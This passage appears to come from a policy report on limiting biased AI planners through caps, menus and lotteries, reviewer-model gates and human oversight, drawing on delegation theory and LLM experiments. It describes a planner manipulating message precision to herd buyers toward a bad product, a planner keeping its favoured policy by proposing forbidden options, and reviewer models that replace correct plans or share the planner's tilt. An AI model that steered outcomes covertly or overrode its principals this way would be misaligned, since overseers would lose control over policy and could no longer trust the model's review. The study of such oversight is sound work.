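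To enforce a limit, the program needs the policy in a form it can read, such as a list of numbers. It compares the numbers with the limits and applies the policy if all of them are permitted. The principal has to decide what happens otherwise. Suppose a city allows shutdown levels between 20 and 60 per cent, the current level is 30, and the planner proposes 75. The program could return the proposal for another attempt, apply the nearest permitted level, 60, or keep the level at 30. The last option lets a planner that favours the current policy preserve it by proposing something forbidden every week.

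In a budget, the nearest permitted policy depends on how "nearest" is defined. If the planner's spending lines add up to 110 per cent of the money, the program can shrink them all in proportion or cut only the lines that grew. These repairs give different amounts to pensions and housing, so choosing the repair rule is a policy decision.

Software can also enforce only what it can measure. A ceiling on total spending is easy to check, but a rule that at least 30 per cent must go to older people depends on what counts as spending on older people. If the planner does the counting, it could include a housing project open to all ages. The categories should therefore come from outside the model. If no program can check a requirement, stating it in the prompt may be the only option. It also makes sense to state the enforced limits there, so that the planner makes fewer proposals that the software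 rejects.

### How tight a limit should be

Economists have studied since the 1970s how much freedom to give an agent who knows more than the principal but wants something different. Bengt Holmström set out the problem in his dissertation and in *On The Theory of Delegation*. The principal cannot pay the agent to behave, so it can only control the agent by choosing which decisions to permit. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), an annotated reading list, credits Holmström with finding conditions under which the best set of decisions to permit is a single interval. He also showed that an agent should get more discretion the closer its preferences are to the principal's.

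In the standard case, t is the right policy by the principal's own objective. The planner knows t, but the principal knows only that t is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The planner prefers t + b, where b is its bias, and the loss is the square of the distance between the chosen policy and t. If b is 0.2 and the planner's choice is not limited, it always chooses a policy that is 0.2 too high, so the loss is always 0.2², or 0.040.

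Now add a cap, c. The planner chooses t + b as long as that is below c, and otherwise chooses c. The cap therefore binds when t is above c − b. Averaging the loss over all values of t gives

expected loss = b² × (c − b) + (b³ + (1 − c)³) / 3

The part before the plus sign comes from the cases where the planner's preferred policy is within the cap, and the rest from the cases where the cap binds. As the cap rises, the expected loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. This is the best cap as long as b is at most 0.5. With b at 0.2, the best cap is 0.8 and the expected loss is 0.029. Fixing the policy at 0.5 and ignoring the planner's knowledge gives an expected loss of 0.083, more than twice the loss with no limit.

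*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives a general condition that explains the result. The cap should equal the policy the principal would want on average in the cases where the cap binds. A cap of 0.8 binds when t is between 0.6 and 1, and those values average 0.8.

The cap has no effect in the other 60 per cent of cases, where t is below 0.6 and the planner's choice is still 0.2 too high. These cases account for more than four-fifths of the remaining loss. In general, the best cap for a bias of b removes a share 4b / 3 of the loss, which is 27 per cent for a bias of 0.2 but only 7 per cent for a bias of 0.05. The share rises to two-thirds at a bias of 0.5, but the cap is then also 0.5. The planner would always choose at least that much, so the principal might as well fix the policy.

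Swapping models shows the same weakness. Suppose one planner prefers t + 0.2 and another t − 0.2, and the principal sets a floor of 0.2 as well as a cap of 0.8. The limits reduce the average difference between their choices from 0.40 to 0.24. But when t is 0.5, the planners still choose 0.7 and 0.3, as they would without limits.

The standard case also makes the planner look better by assuming that it knows t. If its estimate of t has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the expected loss without a cap rises from 0.040 to 0.080, and delegation is hardly better than a fixed policy. It is also doubtful that the bias is constant, since a language model's bias depends on the task. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) considers, among other cases, an agent that overreacts. It prefers a lower policy than the principal does when the right one is low and a higher policy when the right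 one is high, so a cap alone would address only the second error.

### Menus and budgets

When the bias changes sharply from case to case, a single interval may no longer be best. In *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, Melumad and Shibano (1991) worked out which decision rules are possible when the principal cannot use payments. They found that with enough disagreement, the best rule jumps from one decision to another instead of changing smoothly. In the version Ball and Gao describe, permitting just two decisions is best when the bias is sensitive enough to circumstances.

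Jia shows that a menu of two policies can completely remove a constant bias if the right policy takes only two values. For example, if the right policy is 0.4 or 0.9 with equal probability and the bias is 0.1, the planner prefers 0.5 or 1.0. When the menu contains only 0.4 and 0.9, the planner chooses the right policy each time because it is the option nearer to its preference. The best cap, at 0.9, still lets the planner choose 0.5 when 0.4 is right. The menu prevents this because its options are more than twice the bias apart, so when the lower policy is right, the higher one is further from the planner's preference.

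This method depends on knowing which policies will be needed. In the standard case, where t can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the best menu of two options is about 0.29 and 0.71. With a bias of 0.2, its expected loss is 0.039, barely below the 0.040 with no limit. A council that lets its planner choose only between "light" and "strict" packages therefore gives up precision for little benefit.

Because a budget involves several decisions at once, it matters whether the limits apply to each line or to the total. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (Kleiner, 2022) studies two decisions with independent right answers and a planner that wants to exceed both by the same amount. If that bias is 0.5 or more, the best separate caps leave the planner no discretion, but fixing the total still leaves some. The planner can then raise one line only by lowering the other, and because its bias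 is the same for both, it splits the total according to the difference in need, as the principal would. Kleiner finds that with a bias of two-thirds, fixing the total is the best arrangement. The expected loss on each line is then 0.042, half of what it would be if both amounts were fixed.

A fixed total does not protect against a planner that is biased toward moving money from one budget line to another. If the planner allocates 0.2 too much to housing and 0.2 too little to pensions, the total is still right, so fixing it leaves the whole bias in place. The models in the social-budget experiment showed this kind of bias, since they allocated different amounts to pensions from the same fixed sum. To constrain them, Spain would need to set a minimum for pension spending or limit how much money can move between areas.

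### Unknown risks and limits set by lottery

The best cap in the standard case depends on how often each value of t occurs, but a new planner facing a new kind of crisis may have no record of those frequencies. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) ask what a principal should do if it knows only that t lies between 0 and 1 and wants to minimize its worst expected loss.

They prove that in that case ordinary limits do not reduce the worst-case loss for biases up to 0.5. With a bias of 0.2 and a cap at 0.8, the planner still chooses 0.7 when 0.5 is right, and the loss is 0.040, the same as without the cap. Every other fixed limit that leaves real discretion also fails to reduce the loss in some case. A fixed policy does worse. If it is fixed at 0.5, it can be off by 0.5, for a loss of 0.25.

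Choosing the limits by lottery can improve on this. In an example with a bias of 0.5, He and colleagues fix the policy at 0.25 with probability one-third and otherwise let the planner choose any policy from 0.5 to 1. The worst expected loss falls from 0.25 to about 0.19 because the two arrangements produce their largest losses in different cases. The best lottery always permits one low default policy, always forbids a range just above it, and sometimes permits an interval above that range, with random endpoints. The same design remains best if the principal knows only an upper bound on the bias, which is a more realistic assumption for a language model.

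A lottery helps very little when the bias is moderate. The formula in *Delegation without Priors* shows that, with a bias of 0.2, the best lottery lowers the worst expected loss from 0.040 to 0.039. Jia considers a principal that also knows the average right policy and finds that the best arrangement is a random cap, which a program draws and reveals before the planner chooses. He concedes that governments rarely set legal caps by lottery. Citizens who lost a benefit because of a random draw would have a fair complaint, so a ministry would need a much larger gain to justify a lottery.

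### Limiting how many cases the model can influence

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) applies similar ideas to an AI adviser that may be working against its principal. In its example, doctors know that a risky treatment helps 40 per cent of patients. Treating someone it helps is worth 1, treating anyone else is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. Fudenberg and Liang give the AI one more patient characteristic, which splits the patients into groups of 60 and 40 per cent, and ask how it relates to the treatment's success.

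In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who benefit, the AI reports this, and the average gain is 0.4 per patient. But a hostile AI could report that two-thirds of the larger group benefit and nobody else does. That also averages to the known success rate of 40 per cent, so a limit that checks only totals would miss the deception. The doctors would then treat the larger group, none of whom benefits, and the average loss would be 0.6 per patient.

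Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting how many patients the AI's information can affect. Suppose the treatment helps 25 per cent of patients and the characteristic picks out only 1 per cent of patients. A hostile AI can then cause the wrong treatment of at most 1 per cent, but an honest AI can help no more than 1 per cent. The protection also weakens when the share of patients known to benefit from treatment is near one-half, because a false report can then make treating the other 99 per cent look worthwhile.

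Their AI either shares the doctors' goals completely or wants the reverse, but a built-in policy bias usually falls somewhere in between. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) allows for partial disagreement. It finds that a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision only to an agent with nearly the same values, but that a capable agent with somewhat different values can still be worth using on the problems it will actually face. In the standard case, an unrestricted planner is better than a fixed policy if its bias is below about 0.29. A principal could therefore delegate only the decisions on which the model's bias is small.

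### Subtracting a measured bias

If a planner always chooses a policy that is 0.2 too high, the principal could let it choose and then subtract 0.2. In the standard case this reduces the loss to zero, which no cap can do. If the estimate of the bias is off by e, every policy is off by e too, and the loss is e².

The table compares the expected losses of the two methods when the principal has measured a bias of 0.2 but the true bias may differ.

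| True bias | No constraint | Cap at 0.8 | Subtract 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.090 |
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.040 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.088 | 0.040 |

Subtraction tolerates a fair amount of error. It beats the cap when the true bias is between 0.1 and about 0.57. But if the true bias is below 0.1, perhaps because the supplier has released a new version, subtraction is worse than leaving the planner alone. The cap does little harm then because it rarely binds.

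An accurate average isn't enough if the bias varies. Suppose the bias is 0.5 in half of the decisions and −0.1 in the other half. The average is 0.2, as measured, but subtracting it leaves every policy off by 0.3, for a loss of 0.090, which is more than the cap's loss of 0.065. The pension shortfall varied in this way between models and countries.

Measuring a bias also requires a set of test decisions for which the principal has already determined what it would have chosen. The correction applies only to numbers. A city can subtract 5 points from a shutdown level, but it cannot make the same kind of correction to a choice between a car park for people living in their vehicles and grants to convert buildings.

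Correcting a human agent's proposals is also difficult because the agent can adjust to the correction. An official who knows that the ministry will subtract 0.2 can ask for t + 0.4 and get the same policy as before. A cap prevents this, which is one reason delegation theory concentrates on permitted sets. A language model with no information about the correction has no reason to inflate its proposals. It might start to do so if its developers trained it on the corrected results, or if the prompt described both the correction and a goal for the model to pursue.

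### A planner that controls only information

*Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a planner can achieve under limits that look very tight. In the model, people decide one after another whether to buy a new car, which is either good or bad. Nobody, including the planner, knows which. Each person sees what earlier people decided and receives a private message about the car. The message is correct with a probability, called its precision, between 0.5 (a coin toss) and 1.

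The planner can only set the precision of each message, and it is penalised for moving that precision away from a baseline. It cannot lie or select favourable facts, it has no information that the buyers lack, and everyone can observe the precision it chooses. One version of the planner aims to help people choose correctly, while the biased version aims to get them to buy the car, whatever it is like.

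The biased planner's power comes from the way people learn from each other. Suppose earlier purchases have convinced everyone that the car is good with a probability of 60 per cent, and the baseline precision is 0.7. A discouraging message would lower the next buyer's estimate to 39 per cent, so she would not buy, and the people after her would take her refusal as a warning. If the planner lowers the precision to 0.59, the same message lowers her estimate only to 51 per cent, and she buys anyway. Since she would have bought after either message, the next person learns nothing from her purchase and also starts from 60 per cent. The planner can repeat this step indefinitely, so even if the car is bad, everyone buys it and nobody learns that it is bad from other people's purchases.

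Arghal and colleagues calculated the best strategy for each version of the planner, then ran a simulation in which LG's EXAONE Deep 32B played the planner and the buyers and wrote the messages. For most levels of public belief, the precision it chose as planner was within 10 per cent of the calculated optimum. The formal model measures social welfare by the losses from wrong decisions. When the car was bad, the calculated and language-model versions of the biased planners both increased those losses by 40 to 50 per cent compared with leaving the messages at the baseline.

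The figure measures how much damage is possible, not how much a typical model would do. The researchers prompted the planner to be biased and set the car's quality to bad. If the car were good, pushing sales would be in the buyers' interest. They also used only one model and simulated buyers.

Even so, the experiment suggests that a permitted set can give a planner more power than its narrow appearance implies. The planner controlled one number per person, but each choice also affected everyone who was watching. A health ministry's planner that decides only how detailed each district's infection figures are might have similar power. The principal should run the swap test with the limits in place, using two planners that push outcomes as far as they can in opposite directions, and compare the results.

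Where a limit is set can matter more than how much it excludes. With a baseline of 0.7, a rule that keeps precision between 0.55 and 0.75 removes three-fifths of the planner's range but still allows the step to 0.59. A rule that lets the planner raise precision from the baseline but never lower it removes only two-fifths. Arghal and colleagues prove that, in their formal model, more precise messages never reduce expected welfare, so under the second rule even a biased planner could not make buyers worse off than the baseline would, averaged over good and bad cars. They did not test this rule in the simulation, where the buyers were less rational than the theory assumes.

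### Who sets the limits, and what they forbid

Whoever sets the planner's limits makes part of the policy. Laussel and Long (2019) model a constitution in which the median voter sets a floor and a cap for a future politician whose preferences are still unknown. They find that the range should be wider the more uncertain voters are about the circumstances the politician will face. A legislature could similarly set the limits for a ministry's AI planner. If the ministry sets them itself, it can widen them whenever it likes a policy the planner would choose outside them, so they constrain the planner but not the ministry. If the planner drafts the limits, its bias can influence which policies they forbid.

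A ministry that uses several models also has to decide whether to set separate limits for each. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, considers a principal that doesn't know how biased its agent is and could offer a choice of terms, so that agents with different biases pick different ones. If large errors are bad enough compared with small ones, the best policy is instead a single cap for every agent. A government worried mainly about disasters therefore has reason to publish one set of limits for every supplier's model.

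Any limit will at some point forbid the right policy. The city that limits its planner to shutdowns of 20 to 60 per cent might face a new variant that each infected person passes to three others instead of two. The epidemic would then shrink only with a shutdown above 83 per cent. At the permitted maximum of 60 per cent, each case would lead to about 1.6 more.

The standard case shows roughly how rare such events must be for the cap to be worthwhile. Suppose the principal expects t to be at most 1, but occasionally it is 1.5. The cap at 0.8 then leads to a loss of 0.49, compared with 0.04 for the planner's own choice. In ordinary cases the cap reduces the loss by only about 0.011, so it does more harm than good if the unforeseen case arises more often than about once in 43 decisions, which is a little more than once a year for a planner that decides every week.

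The principal can reserve a high policy for unusual cases by leaving a gap below it in the permitted set. Suppose the principal permits everything up to 0.8 and also the single policy 1.6. A planner with a bias of 0.2 never wants more than 1.2 in ordinary cases, and 1.2 is no closer to 1.6 than to 0.8, so it has no reason to choose 1.6. When t is 1.5, it wants 1.7 and chooses 1.6, for a loss of only 0.01. But the gap has to be wide enough for the planner's actual bias. With the same permitted set, a planner with a bias of 0.4 would choose 1.6 in a fifth of ordinary cases and overshoot badly each time. Ball and Gao find that a range plus one isolated high option can be best for another reason: the prospect of using the high option encourages the agent to gather information.

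When the bias is unknown, it is safer if the planner doesn't control when it may exceed the limit. A program could widen the shutdown range once hospital admissions pass a published number, but an unforeseen emergency may not show up in a measure chosen in advance. The planner could instead ask an official for permission. That covers a wider range of emergencies, but it takes time, and the official would probably be judging the emergency from a description that the planner wrote.

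## Having a second model review the plan

If officials can't judge every plan themselves, a ministry can have a second language model do it. The reviewer reads the planner's proposal and either approves it or recommends another. Training has also given the reviewer a ranking of policies that nobody chose, so it may not reliably check the planner's built-in bias.

Suppose the planner proposes a top tax rate of 73 per cent for a ministry that has never stated its value weights. If a reviewer with different weights recommends 42.5 per cent and its recommendation is binding, the country gets that rate only because this model made the final decision. A reviewer with the same weights as the planner will approve 73 per cent, and its approval will look like independent confirmation although it adds nothing. The swap test therefore applies to the reviewer as well as the planner.

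### When the reviewer may overrule the planner

A biased or careless reviewer does more harm when it can replace plans more freely. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, September 2026) compared two rules for replacing plans. Each task offers seven plans. The planner must first rule out any that fail a binding requirement protecting one group, then choose the plan with the best total result from the rest.

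The table uses invented numbers to show three plans for a city that may spend up to $100 million and must cover at least 60 per cent of its older residents.

| Plan | Cost ($ million) | Older residents covered (%) | Total benefit | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 62 | 80 | Correct |
| 2 | 95 | 90 | 55 | Compliant but not the best |
| 3 | 90 | 40 | 95 | In violation |

Formally, let g(a) be 1 if plan a meets the binding duty and 0 if it doesn't. The best plan, a*, has the best total among all plans with g(a) = 1. A proposed plan p is then in one of three states:

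C (correct): p = a*

V (in violation): g(p) = 0

U (compliant but improvable): g(p) = 1 and p ≠ a*

The reviewer returns a structured record with the figures for the proposal, a judgement on whether it breaks the duty, a recommended plan r and the figures for r. Under broad authority, the recommendation binds as long as a program can read the record:

final plan = r if the record is readable, otherwise p

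Under the evidence gate, the recommendation binds only with proof:

final plan = r if the record proves that g(p) = 0 and g(r) = 1, otherwise p

A program checks the reviewer's figures against the task data, so a false claim of a violation has no effect. If the planner proposes plan 3, the reviewer can replace it with a compliant plan by correctly reporting plan 3's 40 per cent coverage and the compliant plan's figures. The gate accepts either plan 1 or plan 2 as the repair. If the planner proposes plan 1 or plan 2, the reviewer has no violation to prove and the proposal stands.

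Ali applied both rules to the same response from the reviewer, so any difference in the final plan comes from the rule alone. The reviewers were compressed versions of Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, two open models small enough to run on a desktop computer, and they worked on two sets of 96 tasks. In the spatial tasks, seven imaginary parties and seven policies are points in a space, and a party loses more the further the chosen policy is from its ideal. The best plan has the lowest total loss among those that keep one protected party's loss below a threshold. In the portfolio tasks, each plan is a bundle of public projects, and the best plan has the highest total benefit among those that stay within a budget and provide a minimum coverage for a protected group. Each model reviewed every task three times, once for each state of the proposal.

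### What broad authority spoils and what the gate blocks

The table shows the percentage of tasks that ended with the best plan under the gate, minus the percentage under broad authority.

| Tasks | Model | Correct proposals | Proposals in violation | Improvable proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Qwen | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Spatial | Mistral | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolio | Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
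| Portfolio | Mistral | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

On the spatial tasks, broad review by each model replaced 85 of the 96 correct plans with worse ones, while the gate kept all 96. A gate that requires proof of a violation can neither lose a correct plan nor improve a compliant one, so its advantage on correct plans and disadvantage on improvable ones follow from the rules, and only the sizes of these differences are findings. The gate lost little on the spatial tasks, because broad review found the best plan for only 2 (Qwen) and 6 (Mistral) of the 96 improvable proposals. On portfolios, the reviewers were much better at improving compliant plans, and the gate blocked all of those improvements.

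In an earlier, simpler version of the spatial test, only one of the seven options met the threshold, and broad review spoiled just 8 correct plans out of 96 for Qwen and 5 for Mistral. This suggests that both models could usually tell whether a plan complied, but failed when several plans complied and they had to find the best.

The review form may also have encouraged changes, because it always required a recommendation, although the reviewer could name the plan already proposed. Ali therefore added explicit options to retain the plan, replace it, or escalate the case if the reviewer couldn't verify the comparison, and tested them on 48 of the spatial tasks. Neither model escalated any case. Qwen now retained all 48 correct plans, but also all 48 improvable ones and 19 of the 48 that broke the duty. Mistral replaced all 48 correct plans, three of them with plans that broke the duty. It also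 replaced 46 of the 48 improvable plans, reaching the best plan in 30 cases and creating five new violations.

Mistral behaved roughly like a reviewer that changes every proposal. Such a reviewer will always make a correct plan worse and has a fair chance of improving an incorrect one. A ministry that had tested the new form only on Qwen would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

### Which rule wins depends on the planner

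A ministry chooses one rule for all proposals, before it knows which state each will be in. Let π be the share of proposals in each state and δ the corresponding figure from the table. The gate's overall advantage is the weighted sum

Δ = πC × δC + πV × δV + πU × δU

Suppose 20 per cent of a planner's proposals are correct, 10 per cent break the duty and 70 per cent are improvable. For Qwen on the spatial tasks, the gate then gains

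0.2 × 88.5 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.7 × (−2.1) = +16.2 points

For Mistral on portfolios, it loses heavily:

0.2 × 40.6 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.7 × (−87.5) = −53.1 points

The same shares give about +13 for Mistral on the spatial tasks and −24 for Qwen on portfolios, so the kind of task mattered more here than the choice of model. Adding one field to the form, an explicit option to retain the plan, changes Mistral's spatial figures to +100 for correct plans and −62.5 for improvable ones. If the gate again causes no loss on violations, the total falls from +13 to about −24, and the other rule becomes better.

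The break-even points are just as far apart. If no proposal breaks the duty, the gate is better on the spatial tasks once 2.3 per cent of Qwen's proposals or 6.6 per cent of Mistral's are correct. On portfolios, it is better once 46.2 per cent of Qwen's or 68.3 per cent of Mistral's are correct. A ministry would therefore need to know how often its own planner is right, which it can measure only on past cases where it has already determined the right plan.

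The sum counts a plan that breaks the law and one slightly less than ideal as equal failures, though most governments wouldn't. When Ali counted only compliance, with the three states equally common, the gate did better in all four combinations, by 1.0 to 28.5 points.

### The tilt that a compliance check leaves in place

All of these proposals were planted. Ali also had each model write its own plan for each of the 96 spatial tasks and had a separate session of the same model review it. Qwen produced 8 correct plans, 14 violations and 74 improvable plans, while Mistral produced 4, 3 and 89. With these shares, the weighted sum predicts that the gate gains 5.8 points for Qwen and loses 2.1 for Mistral. The measured changes were +6.3 and −2.1, so within the benchmark the formula predicted the results well.

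Review barely improved the quality of these plans. Qwen had the best plan in 8 of the 96 tasks without review, 3 with broad review and 9 with the gate. Mistral's counts, in the same order, were 4, 6 and 4.

Nearly all the improvable plans minimised the protected party's loss instead of the total loss (68 of Qwen's 74 and 88 of Mistral's 89). These plans resemble plan 2 in the city example, which covers 90 per cent of older residents when 60 per cent was enough and gives up almost a third of the total benefit. They comply with the binding duty, so a reviewer has no violation to prove. After review under the gate, at least 71 per cent of Qwen's final plans and 92 per cent of Mistral's still favoured the protected party in this way.

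This matters more for constraining a policy planner than the 85 spoiled plans do, because a built-in bias rarely needs to break a rule. A budget planner that favours housing can give pensions exactly the legal minimum and put everything else into housing, and a reviewer that checks only the minimum will pass the budget every time. Such a reviewer in effect adds one more limit on which plans are permitted, like those a ministry can set before the plan is made, and leaves the planner the same discretion within that limit.

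It is less clear whether the tilt in these experiments was a preference. The models went beyond their instructions, always in the same direction, which fits the definition of a built-in bias. But they may have misread the task, since the protected party came first in the instructions and a model could easily take "first satisfy this party" to mean "satisfy it as far as possible". Ali attributes the pattern to this particular prompt. An experimenter could check by stating the same threshold as a plain numerical condition, without calling anybody protected. If the plans still favoured that party, a misunderstanding of the word "protected" would no longer explain the tilt.

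Broad authority didn't remove the tilt either, because the reviewer seems to have had it too. In the controlled spatial tasks, at most 3 of Mistral's 288 reviews under broad authority ended in a violation. Mistral replaced 85 correct plans with wrong ones, so nearly all of those replacements must have complied but had a worse total, as we would expect from a reviewer that puts the protected party first. The tilt could also enter through repairs under the gate. Going by the study's totals, the repair of a violating plan was the best plan in only about 10 of 96 cases for Qwen and 7 for Mistral. In the other cases, the reviewer's own choice among the plans became policy.

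To address this, the gate could also accept a recommendation if the record proves that it complies and has a better total than the proposal. The reviewer could then replace plan 2 with plan 1 by showing that plan 1 has a benefit of 80 and plan 2 only 55. It could never use this rule to replace a correct plan, because no compliant plan has a better total. Ali didn't test such a gate, and instead suggests sending recommendations that improve only the total to another vote or to a person. The extended gate works only if the principal has stated an objective that a program can compute. If a program can compute it for every available plan, it can pick the best one without a reviewer, so the gate would be useful when the list of plans is open and a reviewer may think of a new one.

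A single author ran the experiment on synthetic tasks, using two small models far behind the leading ones of late 2026. Stronger models may spoil fewer correct plans. The parties were points in a space and the portfolios were rows of numbers, so the tasks could not trigger a political preference about pensions or taxes. The study therefore shows how a gate affects a tilt, but not how large a political tilt a reviewer would have.

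### What a model acting as judge misses

The gate relies on a program to check the figures. But a real plan also comes with a lot of written justification that no program can check, so a ministry would have to rely on the reviewer's reading of it. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, had six models write explanatory memoranda for 15 Romanian law proposals, five times per proposal. A judge model then scored the 450 texts from 1 to 5 against the official memoranda on how many of the official arguments they covered, whether the facts agreed, and how close they were overall.

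The judge used only the top of the scale, never scoring below 3. It gave Llama 3.3 70B a 4 for coverage of arguments in 97 per cent of cases. Longer texts also got higher scores for closeness, with a correlation of 0.56. The three top models wrote between 5,500 and 8,600 characters, and the other three about 3,000. Longer texts may contain more of the official arguments, but a judge that gives higher scores for length alone would also give higher scores to a planner that pads its reasons.

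Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 4.45 for coverage and 4.09 for facts. Its texts had the right kinds of argument in the right order, but they also had invented article numbers and wrong dates. Lucau and Voicu conclude that the judge captures structure and misses factual precision. Their evidence is incomplete, because they had no human count of factual errors to compare with the scores, and the judge did mark Haiku down for its facts. The judge's lenient scores are still a reason for caution, because it could check the texts against the official memorandum and a reviewer in a ministry would have nothing equivalent.

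The models had the most trouble justifying law proposals that depended on domestic politics. For one that earmarked money for a particular religious institution, they drew on general templates and produced plausible reasons that had little to do with the real justification, yet the judge still gave them an average of 3.93 for closeness to it. Proposals that followed a familiar pattern, such as carrying out an EU directive, averaged 4.53, only 0.6 points higher.

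Lucau and Voicu describe review by a second model as a second-order agency problem, since the legislator who couldn't assess the adviser now has to trust a judge that is just as hard to assess. They also argue that ignorance of local circumstances is a bigger risk than ideological bias, but their experiment can't support that comparison because it didn't measure ideological bias.

### Reviewers from different developers

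In Ali's experiments, the same model served as planner and reviewer, so a natural remedy is to use another company's model as the reviewer. This helps to the extent that the two models make different mistakes and have different preferences.

The evidence that different models make independent mistakes is weak. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random guesses. Coming from the same company was associated with an increase of only about 2 percentage points in that rate, and greater accuracy with an increase of about 5 points for each standard deviation. Part of the agreement may come from questions whose official answer is wrong, because accurate models would give the same correct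 answer and be marked wrong, but that is unlikely to account for a gap this wide.

Shared mistakes matter because a reviewer without an answer key judges a claim by comparing it with the answer it would have given. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they agreed with them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested nine judges, and all of them gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated the small Qwen2.5-7B as 71 per cent correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67 per cent, although Llama scored 51 per cent on the multiple-choice version of the test and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 per cent.

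In policy, the models' shared mistakes may all be in the same direction. Lee and colleagues tested the economic forecasts of 20 models and found that 17 leaned towards the interventionist side. Both models lean that way in 136 of the 190 possible pairs, so a ministry that picked a planner and a reviewer at random from the 20 would most likely get a reviewer inclined to accept the planner's slanted forecasts.

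*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even stronger overlap. On 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro describes the three as a single oracle with noise. That figure probably exaggerates the overlap, because an error here is the predicted probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias. Better evidence of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points.

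A model from a second developer does seem to notice some things the first model misses. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts, and plant five errors in each. Two fresh sessions of Claude together found 64 of the 150 errors, while one session of Claude and one of GPT-5.4 found 85. But two sessions of GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, rather than from using two different models. Song also couldn't check the records of the Claude reviews against the model's raw output. Even the mixed pair missed 65 errors, and adding more reviewers doesn't necessarily solve this. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds that mixing model families on a panel does not by itself make their errors independent if they all get the same prompt.

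The evidence on shared preferences is more mixed. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested five American and five Chinese models on 3,000 everyday dilemmas, in which each possible action stood for a value such as security or benevolence. The models' totals for each value were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 or more for every pair, but the average of 47 people matched the models' average just as closely. The totals also don't show whether the models made the same individual decisions, since two models could disagree on half the dilemmas and still choose each value equally often.

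*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) profiled 23 leading models on five values and found real differences. Safety ranked first for nine models, honesty for seven and equity for seven. Neither helpfulness nor autonomy ranked first for any model, so a principal who cares most about people's freedom to choose would have found no reviewer in that group with the same priority.

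The social budgets show both patterns. If a reviewer with broad authority reset pensions in the other model's Spanish budget to its own preferred share, Claude would triple GPT-4o's figure and GPT-4o would cut Claude's by more than two-thirds. Either way, pensions would stay well below their real share. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán also found that Claude and DeepSeek, one American and one Chinese, were the two most similar models overall, so a supplier's nationality is a poor predictor of how much its model will differ. Grok 4.20, which opposed almost every change in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, might veto nearly every reform a planner suggested.

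Models that show different political leanings in their own answers can still judge other texts alike. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used three models from different companies to score texts from −100 (right) to 100 (left). The judges were chosen for their different leanings, with Grok-4.1 furthest to the right and GPT-4.1-mini furthest to the left. They agreed closely, and their average score for a reply written to be balanced was 15.5, slightly left of centre. A reviewer that scored plans this way would push a balanced plan to the right. The result rests on one balanced reply, which may really have leaned left, but it suggests that a ministry can't assemble a balanced panel just by picking reviewers with opposite political scores.

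Having the planner and the reviewer argue until they agree risks pulling the plan towards one political side. Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, staged ten-round debates on subjects such as gun violence and abortion between a Republican, a Democrat and an agent with no stated party. The agent without a party sided mostly with the Democrat, and the Republican gradually moved towards the other two. This happened with small models from several developers. Sharing an underlying model had no clear effect on which opponent the agent without a party sided with. A single small model, Mistral 7B, scored all the positions, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

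A ministry can test a prospective reviewer by having it review two altered copies of a budget the ministry has already approved. One copy should move $5 billion from pensions to housing, and the other should move the same amount from housing to pensions. Both should satisfy every formal rule, and the ministry should consider them equally bad. If the reviewer objects to one far more often than the other, it is biased on this question, whatever its score on a political questionnaire. If it approves both, it is only checking compliance and will not correct for the planner's preferences.

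## Leaving the decision to people, and government rules for the models they use

A ministry that trusts neither the planner nor a reviewing model can leave the decision to a person and use the model only as an adviser. Official guidance often relies on this arrangement, known as keeping a "human in the loop". The model's bias can then affect the policy only by changing the person's choice, and several experiments have tested whether it does.

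### Budgets before and after a conversation

Fisher, Feng and colleagues, in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024; published at a conference in July 2025), had 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, act as mayor of a city. Each participant divided the city's remaining funds between education, welfare, public safety and veterans, discussed the result with a chatbot and then submitted a final budget. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, with hidden instructions that made it liberal for some participants, conservative for others and neutral for the rest.

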